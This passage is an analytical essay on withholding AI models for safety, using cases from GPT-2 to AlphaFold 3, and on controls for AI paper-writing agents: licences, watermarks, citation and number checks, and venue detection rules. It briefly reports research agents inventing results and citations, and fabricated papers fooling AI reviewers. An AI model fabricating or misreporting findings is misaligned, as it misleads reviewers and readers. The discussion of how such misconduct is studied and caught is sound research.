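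Meta's Galactica team did not give a reason for halting its demo. In a statement reported in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), the team thanked people for their feedback and offered the models to researchers who wanted to study them. The restriction was even weaker in practice, since Snoswell and Burgess (2022) noted in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that anyone could still get the code.

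Meta had therefore removed only the easiest way to use Galactica. This may have deterred casual users, but anyone with some technical skill could keep using it. Within weeks, ChatGPT gave casual users a more capable writing tool than Galactica, so the withdrawal became irrelevant even without an outside developer copying the model.

### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with DNA, RNA and other molecules. Google DeepMind described it in *Nature* in May 2024 but did not publish the code or the weights. Researchers could use it only through a website that limited what they could do. DeepMind said this balanced access for researchers against its commercial interests, according to a *Nature* report reproduced in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using AlphaFold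 3 to develop drugs.

Many biologists were furious because other scientists could not properly check the results. One of the paper's reviewers, Roland Dunbrack, repeatedly asked for the code but never got it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind* (2024). Dunbrack then helped write a protest letter to the journal. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* reports that more than 1,000 scientists signed it.

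DeepMind quickly promised to release the model for academic use within six months. A writer in Undark objected that a social media post was not a binding agreement, but DeepMind kept its word. Goddard (2024) announced the release in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* on 11 November, almost exactly six months after the paper. The licence allowed only non-commercial use, and scientists had to apply for the weights. DeepMind considered only applicants with an academic affiliation.

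By then the Chinese company Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery had already released similar models, about four months after the *Nature* paper. OpenFold3, a more open rebuild, followed in October 2025. Companies had a strong reason to support such projects because DeepMind's licence did not let them use the original. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* quotes Woody Sherman, who chairs the OpenFold project's executive committee and is a founder of a drug company.

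### Leaving out part of the training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning something dangerous. Evo 2 is an openly available model trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life. Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year* explains that its developers left out viruses that infect humans to reduce the risk of misuse. The exclusion was broader, according to NVIDIA, which helped develop the model, and covered viruses of all eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025) later found that the exclusion had clear limits.

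Leaving out data is likely to work even less well when the dangerous skill depends heavily on useful ones. Much of a language model's hacking ability, for example, is probably ordinary programming skill, which few developers would want to remove. Similarly, a model that can write good papers can also write misleading ones.

A developer that publishes a model's weights also can't withdraw whatever dangerous ability remains. The UK's AI Security Institute warned about this after tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight language model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. In its report, the institute described the growing hacking ability of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

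### One model, two versions

Anthropic has dealt with hacking by keeping its model on its own servers and offering different users different versions. In April 2026 it gave a few organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company considered the model too disruptive for general release and thought no existing safeguards were good enough.

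Less than three months later, Anthropic released a public version. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one base model. Fable 5 was open to everyone and had safeguards against uses such as hacking and dangerous biology. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity, and only selected partners could use it. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the 5.2 versions in November, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

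Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic at first called the model too dangerous to release. Unlike OpenAI, which eventually released the same GPT-2 model it had withheld, Anthropic used the delay to add safeguards and kept the less restricted version private.

The safeguards can also block legitimate work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced false alarms. A company that hosts its model can make such corrections for all users at once.

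It is too early to know how long the restriction will matter. The AI Security Institute has estimated that open models are four to seven months behind the leading ones. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, open models would reach its level between August and November 2026. The estimate is an average, so open models could take longer to match a particular skill. Keeping a model on company servers also doesn't fully protect it from being copied. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's answers to improve it, although that would not copy anything Fable refused to answer.

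### What made a restriction last

| Case | Held back | Reason given | How long it held | What the developer did later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | The three larger versions | Fake news, impersonation and abuse | About six months until a public copy | Published all of them within nine months |
| Grover, 2019 | The largest version, except for approved researchers | Fake news | About four months | Made it public |
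| Galactica, 2022 | The public demo | None | It never limited skilled users | Kept offering the model to researchers |
| AlphaFold 3, 2024 | Code and weights | Commercial interests | About four months until similar models appeared | Released both, with restrictions |
| Evo 2, 2025 | Training data on some viruses | Misuse | Effective only in part | Published the rest of the model |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | The whole model, then a less restricted version | Hacking and dangerous biology | Still in force | Released a version with safeguards |

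#### The cost of copying

Two students were able to copy GPT-2 with donated computing power. Grover's developers put the cost of their largest model at $25,000 for training and $10,000 for collecting the data. Almost any company or government could afford that, so withholding such a model could keep it only from people with very little money or skill.

The need for computing power is a much better barrier to copying a model when training takes a lot of it, but the barrier shrinks over time. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by a factor of five each year. After three years, a model that once cost $50,000 to train would cost $400, which a student could pay. One that cost $100 million would still cost $800,000. This rate is only illustrative, but the cost of copying GPT-2 did fall dramatically. By 2024, according to Willison, training a model of its class cost about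 $20, though that figure was probably for one of the smaller versions.

#### What rivals want

A high cost doesn't protect a model if a rival is willing to pay the cost and give the model away. Several groups that could have released a copy of GPT-2 chose not to, but a single release ended the restriction, an example of the unilateralist's curse. The Brown students published their copy partly to show how easily others could do the same. They also believed that a public model would help people detect fake text.

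Rivals had commercial reasons to copy AlphaFold 3. By contrast, the few companies that can build something like Mythos would mostly rather sell access than give the model away, and they have similar worries about hacking. These interests help keep the weights of the most capable models off the internet for now, but a company such as Moonshot, which attracts users by publishing weights, has different interests.

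Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI was largely unable to learn how far other groups' replications had got, because researchers usually keep unpublished work private. A developer that doesn't know this can't tell whether withholding a model still achieves anything.

#### Knowledge, data or computing power

Knowledge is the hardest of the three to withhold, because announcing a result gives part of it away. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post from the teaching and research group fast.ai, argues that the most important step in developing a technology is often showing that it is possible. OpenAI had shown what a larger language model could do and published a paper on how it worked, so other groups needed only data and computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI took a similar risk when they announced their cryptography findings, although they kept the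 methods secret.

Data can be a stronger barrier if it is private, such as the results of experiments that nobody else has done. GPT-2's data came from a list of public web pages, and the students rebuilt a similar list by following OpenAI's description. They could not match the data exactly because OpenAI had published few details of how it cleaned the text, but this made little difference to the result.

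A writing module does badly on all of these measures. It has no weights of its own, so copying it takes no training, and it needs no private data beyond the user's own results. It contains mostly common knowledge about how to write a paper. Other developers of research agents also have a strong reason to include one, because users want it. DeepScientist's module already had several public equivalents when it was withheld, unlike GPT-2, which had none when OpenAI began to restrict it.

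Only the base model behind the module resembles Mythos, because it is expensive to copy and its developer can control access to it. The DeepScientist team had no control over that model and could withhold only the inexpensive layer on top. Galactica's demo was a similar layer, and removing it mainly affected people who would not make the effort to run the model themselves.

### Safety reasons and commercial ones

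A developer can claim to be withholding something for safety when it really wants to protect its business. Companies often publish some of their work and protect the rest for commercial reasons, a practice that Joachim Henkel named selective revealing. *Selective revealing in open innovation processes* (Henkel, 2006) draws on 268 survey responses to examine companies that adapt the Linux operating system for devices such as machine tools and phones. These companies voluntarily gave much of their code to the public version of Linux, and other companies helped them improve it in return. They kept back some of the rest to protect their intellectual property.

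Henkel, Schoeberl and Alexy (2014) followed up in *Emergence of openness* by studying companies that make components for these devices. The companies first released the software that runs their components because customers demanded it. Some then found that openness was good for business and became more open, and companies eventually began to compete on how open they were.

This research shows that a company with no safety concerns might still publish some components and withhold others, so a partial release is not itself evidence of concern about safety. What a developer withholds, and from whom, is more informative. The research doesn't show that any AI developer has lied about its reasons.

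AlphaFold 3 is the clearest example of confusion over why a developer withheld part of a model. DeepMind openly cited its commercial interests. But ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* reports that when scientists complained about the missing code, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to suggest that biosecurity was the reason. The article adds that DeepMind had never explicitly given that reason. The eventual licence fits the commercial explanation better, because its ban on commercial use protects Isomorphic Labs from competing drug companies, which are not the most likely to make a biological weapon. The approval process for the weights could serve either purpose.

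Other commercial restrictions are harder to mistake for safety measures. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires certain businesses that sell access to the model to reach a separate agreement with the company, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

The evidence on Anthropic's motives is mixed. Companies commonly sell a restricted version of a product to the public and a fuller one to approved customers, and news that a model is too dangerous to release advertises its abilities well. But safeguards that block legitimate requests annoy paying customers, and a company interested only in revenue would probably have sold the model more widely in April. Commercial and safety motives can also support the same decision, since a company whose product helped criminals attack a hospital would lose business too.

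OpenAI's critics suspected that it wanted publicity more than profit. That motive is harder to test, because a developer gets publicity as soon as it announces that a model is dangerous, whatever it does later. OpenAI did at least spend nine months studying the risks and publish its findings, including evidence that the danger was smaller than it had feared. A company that only wanted publicity would have had little reason to do that.

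There is little sign that the DeepScientist team used safety as a cover for profit. A company following Henkel's pattern would normally keep the part that gives it the greatest advantage and publish the part where outside help is useful. The team planned nearly the opposite. It intended to publish the discovery loop, its main scientific contribution, and withhold the writing module, which was easy to replace. It could have had other private reasons for the delay, such as wanting to stay ahead of rival researchers while it improved the system. But later events resembled those that Henkel and colleagues describe. Users were impatient for the code, rivals had already published theirs, and the team eventually advertised its openness and its writing features together.

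## What do developers use instead of withholding?

Developers who don't withhold the writing module have tried licences that require disclosure, watermarks, gated access and writing modules that check their own claims. Apart from gated access, these measures mostly work on users who intend to be honest, because a dishonest user can ignore a licence, delete a watermark or switch off a check. Rules at preprint servers and conferences also apply to dishonest users, whatever tool they use, but so far they mainly catch authors who did not read their own papers.

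### Disclosure duties and watermarks

Sakana AI and its partners published all of The AI Scientist, including the writing module. The code's licence, a variant of the Responsible AI License, requires users to state clearly in any resulting paper that they used AI. That makes it a use-restricted licence, like the one the DeepScientist team planned and later dropped.

There is no public sign that anyone has enforced such a duty. Sakana AI would have to notice a paper with no disclosure, then show that The AI Scientist wrote it rather than a chatbot running on the same base model. Fortra and Microsoft had an easier job with Cobalt Strike because they could find pirated copies running on servers, whereas a paper contains no copy of the program that wrote it.

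Journals' experience suggests that few authors disclose AI use unless someone checks. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) cites a count in which about 70% of journals had AI policies, but only about 0.1% of the papers examined since 2023 disclosed any use. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. Some authors who disclosed nothing had probably used AI only for light editing, which many policies exempt. But language models had modified the text of up to 22% of computer science papers by September 2024, so light editing is unlikely to explain the whole gap between use and disclosure.

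Authors also have a reason not to disclose that they used a language model. In an experiment that Mirończuk describes, 402 American adults judged researchers who had delegated part of their work either to a language model or to a PhD student. They had less trust in the researchers who used a language model and expected less accurate work from them. The participants were laypeople, and editors might react differently.

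A watermark depends less on the author's honesty because the software adds it. Sakana AI puts one on every paper it generates and recommends that others do the same. This works well for papers the developer publishes, but a user who has the code can delete the instruction that adds the mark or paste the text into a clean template.

A statistical pattern in the choice of words is a harder mark to remove. But adding one means changing how the base model picks each word, and most developers of research agents can't do this because they use a model run by another company. Even if the pattern is added, a user could weaken it by having a second model rewrite the paper.

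#### The workshop test

The AI Scientist's developers took more precautions with their own papers than a licence could make users take. In 2025 they submitted three AI-generated papers to an ICLR workshop on negative and surprising results in deep learning, with approval from a university ethics board and permission from the conference and the workshop's organisers. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication*, reviewers knew that three of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones.

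One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but Yamada and colleagues withdrew it. They had decided beforehand to withdraw all three, whatever the reviewers thought, because they did not want to set a precedent before researchers had agreed on standards for such papers.

The result is less impressive than it sounds. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so three average papers would have produced about two acceptances. People had also picked the most promising ideas and results at each stage, though they did not edit the papers. The team's own researchers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. In the accepted paper, they found inaccurate figure captions and a possible overlap between datasets, beyond the weaknesses the reviewers had raised (Yamada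 et al.).

This was a good way to study AI-written papers without harming the literature. It took some of the reviewers' time, with their organisers' consent, and left nothing in the published record. But the code that produced the papers is public, so anyone else can submit its output without asking permission.

### Gated access and closed agents

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) generated fabricated papers that AI reviewers accepted at rates of up to 82%. They split their release much as the DeepScientist team had proposed a few weeks earlier. The evaluation tools, the detectors, and a selection of the fabricated papers with their reviews are public, but only approved users can get the complete paper generator and its prompts. The licence requires users to declare their intended use and agree not to fabricate academic content for distribution.

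Restricting this generator is easier to justify than withholding DeepScientist's writing module, which could help someone report real experiments. This generator runs no experiments, so few people other than fraud researchers have an honest use for it. Those researchers can apply for access, and anyone who wants to build a detector can start with the public samples.

The approval process may protect less than it seems to, because the team adapted its generator from The AI Scientist, which anyone can download. There seems to be no public count of applications or refusals, so outsiders can't judge how well the process works.

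Some developers keep the entire agent private. Of the six research systems that Liu and colleagues compare in their paper on AutoResearchClaw, only Google's AI co-scientist is not open source. Google at first offered it only to selected research groups. Its agents debate hypotheses and produce ideas for scientists to test, but they do not run experiments. Google therefore restricted a system that generates ideas, the kind of component that the DeepScientist team had meant to publish.

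Papers from a closed agent can still reach reviewers. The start-up Intology kept the code of its agent Zochi private but submitted Zochi's work to scientific venues, and the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) accepted one paper in 2025. Papers from FARS, the closed system that Zhang and colleagues compared with coding agents, are also public. In both cases the developer decides how many papers to produce, and outsiders can't audit the agent the way Beel and colleagues audited The AI Scientist.

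A company that hosts its agent could keep a record of every manuscript the agent writes and let journal editors check submissions against it. The check would still work if someone removed a manuscript's watermark, though heavy rewriting could defeat it. None of these developers is known to offer such a service.

### Writers that check their own claims

Other developers give everyone the writing module but try to stop it from making claims the evidence does not support. They have built checks on numbers, citations and what happens when a result changes.

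#### Numbers

AutoResearchClaw protects its experimental results from tampering. Every number in a draft's main sections has to match a register of results, which the writing agent can read but not change. The experiment code has to report its results through a separate, read-only program, so it can't change how the system measures them.

When drafting begins, the system gives the agent tables already filled from the register. It then extracts every number from the draft and looks for it in the register under the condition the text describes. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results has no match, the system rejects the draft. In other sections, it replaces unmatched numbers with a visible placeholder.

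In the leaf-disease project, this check would stop a draft that claimed 83% accuracy for the new method or credited the old method with the new method's 81.6%. But it would pass a draft that called the 0.6-point gain a major advance, because the number is real and only the description is wrong.

The best evidence that these checks matter is still the small test by Liu and colleagues. When they turned the checks off, most of the papers that passed contained invented values.

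#### Citations

AutoResearchClaw looks up each reference in up to four places. It tries the paper's permanent identifier in the publication registry CrossRef, then its title in the OpenAlex database, then its arXiv number, and finally the search engine Semantic Scholar. A language model then judges whether the reference is relevant and labels it verified, suspicious or hallucinated. The system deletes any references labeled hallucinated before it finishes the draft.

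Human reviewers often miss invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 AI-generated citations to non-existent sources in 53 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. If NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of its 21,575 submissions, those 53 papers were about 1% of accepted papers. The real share could be higher, since other cases may remain undiscovered.

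A database search should catch most references to nonexistent papers with almost no effort, but it can't show whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it. AutoResearchClaw uses a language model to check relevance, even though language models caused the citation problem.

In *Paper Pilot*, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) measured how much strict rules reduce invented citations. They had two commercial language models draft text about real papers under pressure to cite many sources, then checked every citation against arXiv's records. Without these rules, the models invented up to 25% of their citations and never flagged missing evidence. Under Paper Pilot's rules, the same models invented none and marked the gaps with placeholders. No language model judged the results, which makes them more reliable than many in this field. But the developers were testing their own system,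 and they have only preliminary results for its checks on numbers and revisions.

#### Human approval

Paper Pilot also requires a person's approval at eight points. The author has to approve the paper's scope, literature, method, evidence and claims, any decision to overrule an AI reviewer, each section, and the final release. Each point has conditions that block progress, and the system logs the decisions. An AI reviewer can give advice but can't approve anything.

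AutoResearchClaw lets the user choose how much to supervise, from no involvement to approval of every stage. It can pause when its confidence is unusually low, and it learns to pause more often at stages where the user has tended to overrule it. Liu and colleagues compared seven levels of supervision on ten topics. The best papers came from runs where people stepped in at a few important decisions, such as choosing the hypothesis and designing the experiment. Full autonomy and approval of every step both gave worse results.

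This suggests that careful users can supervise the agent usefully without using up all the time it saves. It is less relevant to users who don't care about the result, since they can approve all eight of Paper Pilot's stages without reading anything.

#### Changed results

A paper that has passed every check can still become wrong if someone later corrects an experiment. *AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a ledger that records the evidence each claim depends on. Suppose the leaf paper's main claim needs both the original three runs and a later test on a second set of photographs. If the user withdraws the second test because of a bug, the software marks the claim as unsupported, finds the sentences and decisions that relied on it, and blocks export of the manuscript until they are fixed.

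In a test with 815 simulated corrections, the ledger found every claim that had lost its support if the agent had recorded all the dependencies. When the team removed 5% of the recorded links at random, the ledger missed 17.2% of the invalid claims. With 10% removed, it missed 24.2%.

The failures grow faster than the gaps because a claim often depends on several links, and losing any one can leave it unprotected. If an agent has a 95% chance of recording each of four links, its chance of recording all four is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Kumar and colleagues have not yet tested how reliably real agents record these links. They use "verified" only for things that software can confirm, such as whether a result came from a particular run, and not for the scientific conclusion.

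#### Users can remove the checks

A dishonest user can delete the checks from AutoResearchClaw and AutoResearch, as they can the evidence rules in DeepScientist's public software. Paper Pilot is a set of instructions for an ordinary chatbot, so a user can avoid them just by opening a new chat.

Checks that are on by default could still prevent a lot of bad papers if most of them come from careless people who don't change the settings. Nobody has published data on how many users leave the defaults alone. A developer could find out fairly easily by asking users to share their settings, or by searching GitHub for modified copies with the checks removed.

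### Rules at the point of submission

Several of the most important venues for publishing AI research changed their rules in 2026, and they now forbid quite different things.

arXiv punishes unchecked output. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers show that they did not check what a language model wrote. CERN Courier (2026) gives the threshold as "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples include references to papers that don't exist and leftover comments from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. TechYes reports that a moderator has to document the problem and the section's chair has to confirm it before a ban, and that authors can appeal.

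arXiv also makes it harder to submit in the first place. First-time contributors need an endorsement from an established author, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Its computer science section accepts review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them. These measures apply to everyone, so they also inconvenience honest newcomers.

ICLR relies on disclosure. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every paper to include a section on how its authors used AI. Authors must report using it to propose hypotheses, design experiments, implement methods or interpret results, but disclosure is only "recommended" for drafting parts of the paper. An author would therefore have to disclose using a complete research agent, but not using only a writing module. ICLR evidently worries more about undisclosed help with discovery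 than with writing, the reverse of the DeepScientist team's priority.

ICLR also holds authors responsible for substantial falsehoods and plagiarism produced by a model, and may reject such papers without review. For its 2026 conference, ICLR used detectors to select suspicious cases, which people then examined. It was also preparing severe penalties for authors who submitted many near-identical versions of one paper.

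The main track of NeurIPS has the most permissive rule on writing. NeurIPS (2026) allows authors to use any tool, but they must make sure everything in the paper is correct and original. They must describe an AI agent only if it was an important or unusual part of the method. Invented citations break the conference's code of conduct. If authors violate its code of ethics, the organisers can revoke the paper's publication, tell the authors' institutions and impose sanctions at future conferences.

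ICML's detailed AI policy for 2026 governs reviewers. Authors can require reviewers who use no AI, or allow ones who use it for limited help such as explaining background concepts. Either way, reviewers may not let a model judge the paper. For authors, ICML introduced a rule against "thinly sliced contributions", or many papers with small variations on one theme, because generative AI had made the problem worse. Reviewers must now treat all of an author's other submissions as prior work when they assess each one. This limits the benefit of mass production without requiring anyone to prove that AI wrote the papers.

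Some venues have already imposed penalties. ACL accepted papers for its 2026 conference, then rejected some of them for citing references that did not exist. The organisers had people confirm each case before rejecting a paper, and applied the rule whether a person or a model had invented the reference.

### Detectors and false accusations

It is easy to prove that a reference does not exist, but much harder to prove that a model wrote a paragraph. The NeurIPS 2026 position paper track required authors to write their papers substantially by themselves, and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. To check this, the organisers scored each submission by the share of its passages that Pangram flagged as AI-generated.

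| Share of passages flagged | Other evidence | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None needed | Rejected | 77 |
| At least 80% | Several papers by the same sole author, or a co-author with another rejected paper | Rejected | 79 |
| At least 50% | Authors denied using AI or did not declare it | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Rejected unless the authors gave proof | 123 |

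The organisers rejected 18% of submissions outright and asked for proof from another 13%. The proof had to include a version history with a draft from before the authors used AI, one from after the main AI edits, and the final paper. The authors also had to show that AI had added no new substance and that they had checked its edits.

NeurIPS took false accusations seriously. Audits by Pangram's maker and by outsiders had put the detector's false positive rate below 0.1%. The organisers also ran it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT existed, and it flagged less than half of the passages in every paper. That is good evidence, but a sample of 159 can't rule out a true rate of almost 2%, which would mean about 19 wrongly flagged papers among the track's 969 submissions.

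Papers from 2022 are also easy cases because they were written before modern chatbots existed. The disputed cases in 2026 involve people who wrote a draft and had AI polish it. To test such cases, the organisers took one passage from each of ten older papers and had GPT-5.5 edit it in various ways. Pangram flagged passages with clearly forbidden edits but none with permitted edits. It never flagged a passage in which AI had written 20% or less. Ten samples are too few to reveal an error that happens once in 50 papers.

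The detector also missed some AI text at the strictest threshold. The organisers had ChatGPT write ten complete position papers and scored them using passages of about 100 words. All ten scored at least 70%, but only seven reached 90%.

PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector* summarises a complaint from a rejected author, who ran Pangram on papers by the track's own chairs and got scores between 24% and 69%. A score of 69% would have been enough to reject an author who had declared no AI use, though not one who had declared it. The comparison may be inexact because Pangram's scores depend on passage length.

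Mirończuk reviews concerns that detectors may also wrongly flag authors who write in English as a second language, and that researchers who are never accused may still make their prose blander to avoid suspicion. Second-language authors seem to gain the most from AI writing help, so a strict rule would disadvantage them more than others even if the detector made no mistakes.

Asking a language model to look for fabrication works much worse. Jiang and colleagues gave three models 100 papers, half real and half fabricated. The best model got 67% right but wrongly flagged 45% of the real papers, and the other two did little or no better than guessing. When the team added a fabrication check to the normal review, the models raised more concerns but also gave acceptance-level scores to more papers, up from 28% to 44%. The team recommends that flagged papers be accepted only if a senior reviewer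 overrides the flag. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Does control belong with the venues?

The best argument for controlling AI-written papers at submission is that it covers every tool. A venue's rule applies to DeepScientist, Claude Code, a closed agent and a paper mill's private software. The rule doesn't depend on agreement among developers, so one team publishing a writing module can't undo it. Venues can also impose penalties that matter to researchers, which a developer whose licence has been violated usually can't.

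Venue rules also put the work of verification on the right person by requiring evidence from the author. The NeurIPS position-track organisers argue that someone who submits AI-generated text leaves reviewers to verify it.

Venues can keep the extra work small by checking simple things first. Suppose ICLR's software flags 10% of about 60,000 submissions for references that don't seem to exist, and a person takes 15 minutes to confirm each case. Those checks would take 1,500 hours. Reviewing all the submissions at 3.6 hours each would take 216,000 hours, so the checks would add less than 1%.

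However, the easiest signs to check are also the easiest to remove. AutoResearchClaw deletes invented references before anyone sees them, and DeepScientist's public software strips out phrases that reveal an agent's work. As agents' writing modules improve, arXiv's rule will catch fewer of their papers. Some of those papers will be better as a result, but others will have real references, accurate numbers and a worthless experiment. Integrity experts interviewed for Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed arXiv's ban but doubted that anyone could police it at scale.

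Controls on submissions also work only at venues that choose to enforce them. Publishers that did not check submissions published papers generated by SCIgen, and an author banned by arXiv can still submit elsewhere. A shared list of offenders would help, but it would make a false accusation much more damaging.

The more promising approach is to ask authors for evidence of how they did the work. The NeurIPS organisers expect audit trails like those they requested to become normal. For a paper with experiments, the equivalent would be the logs and code, which greatly improved the AI auditor's accuracy in Luo and colleagues' tests. Someone could fake those records too, but a convincing set of failed runs, code changes and measurements takes more effort to invent than a manuscript. Venues can require the records from everyone, and developers can make them easy to supply by having their agents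 save a complete log by default.
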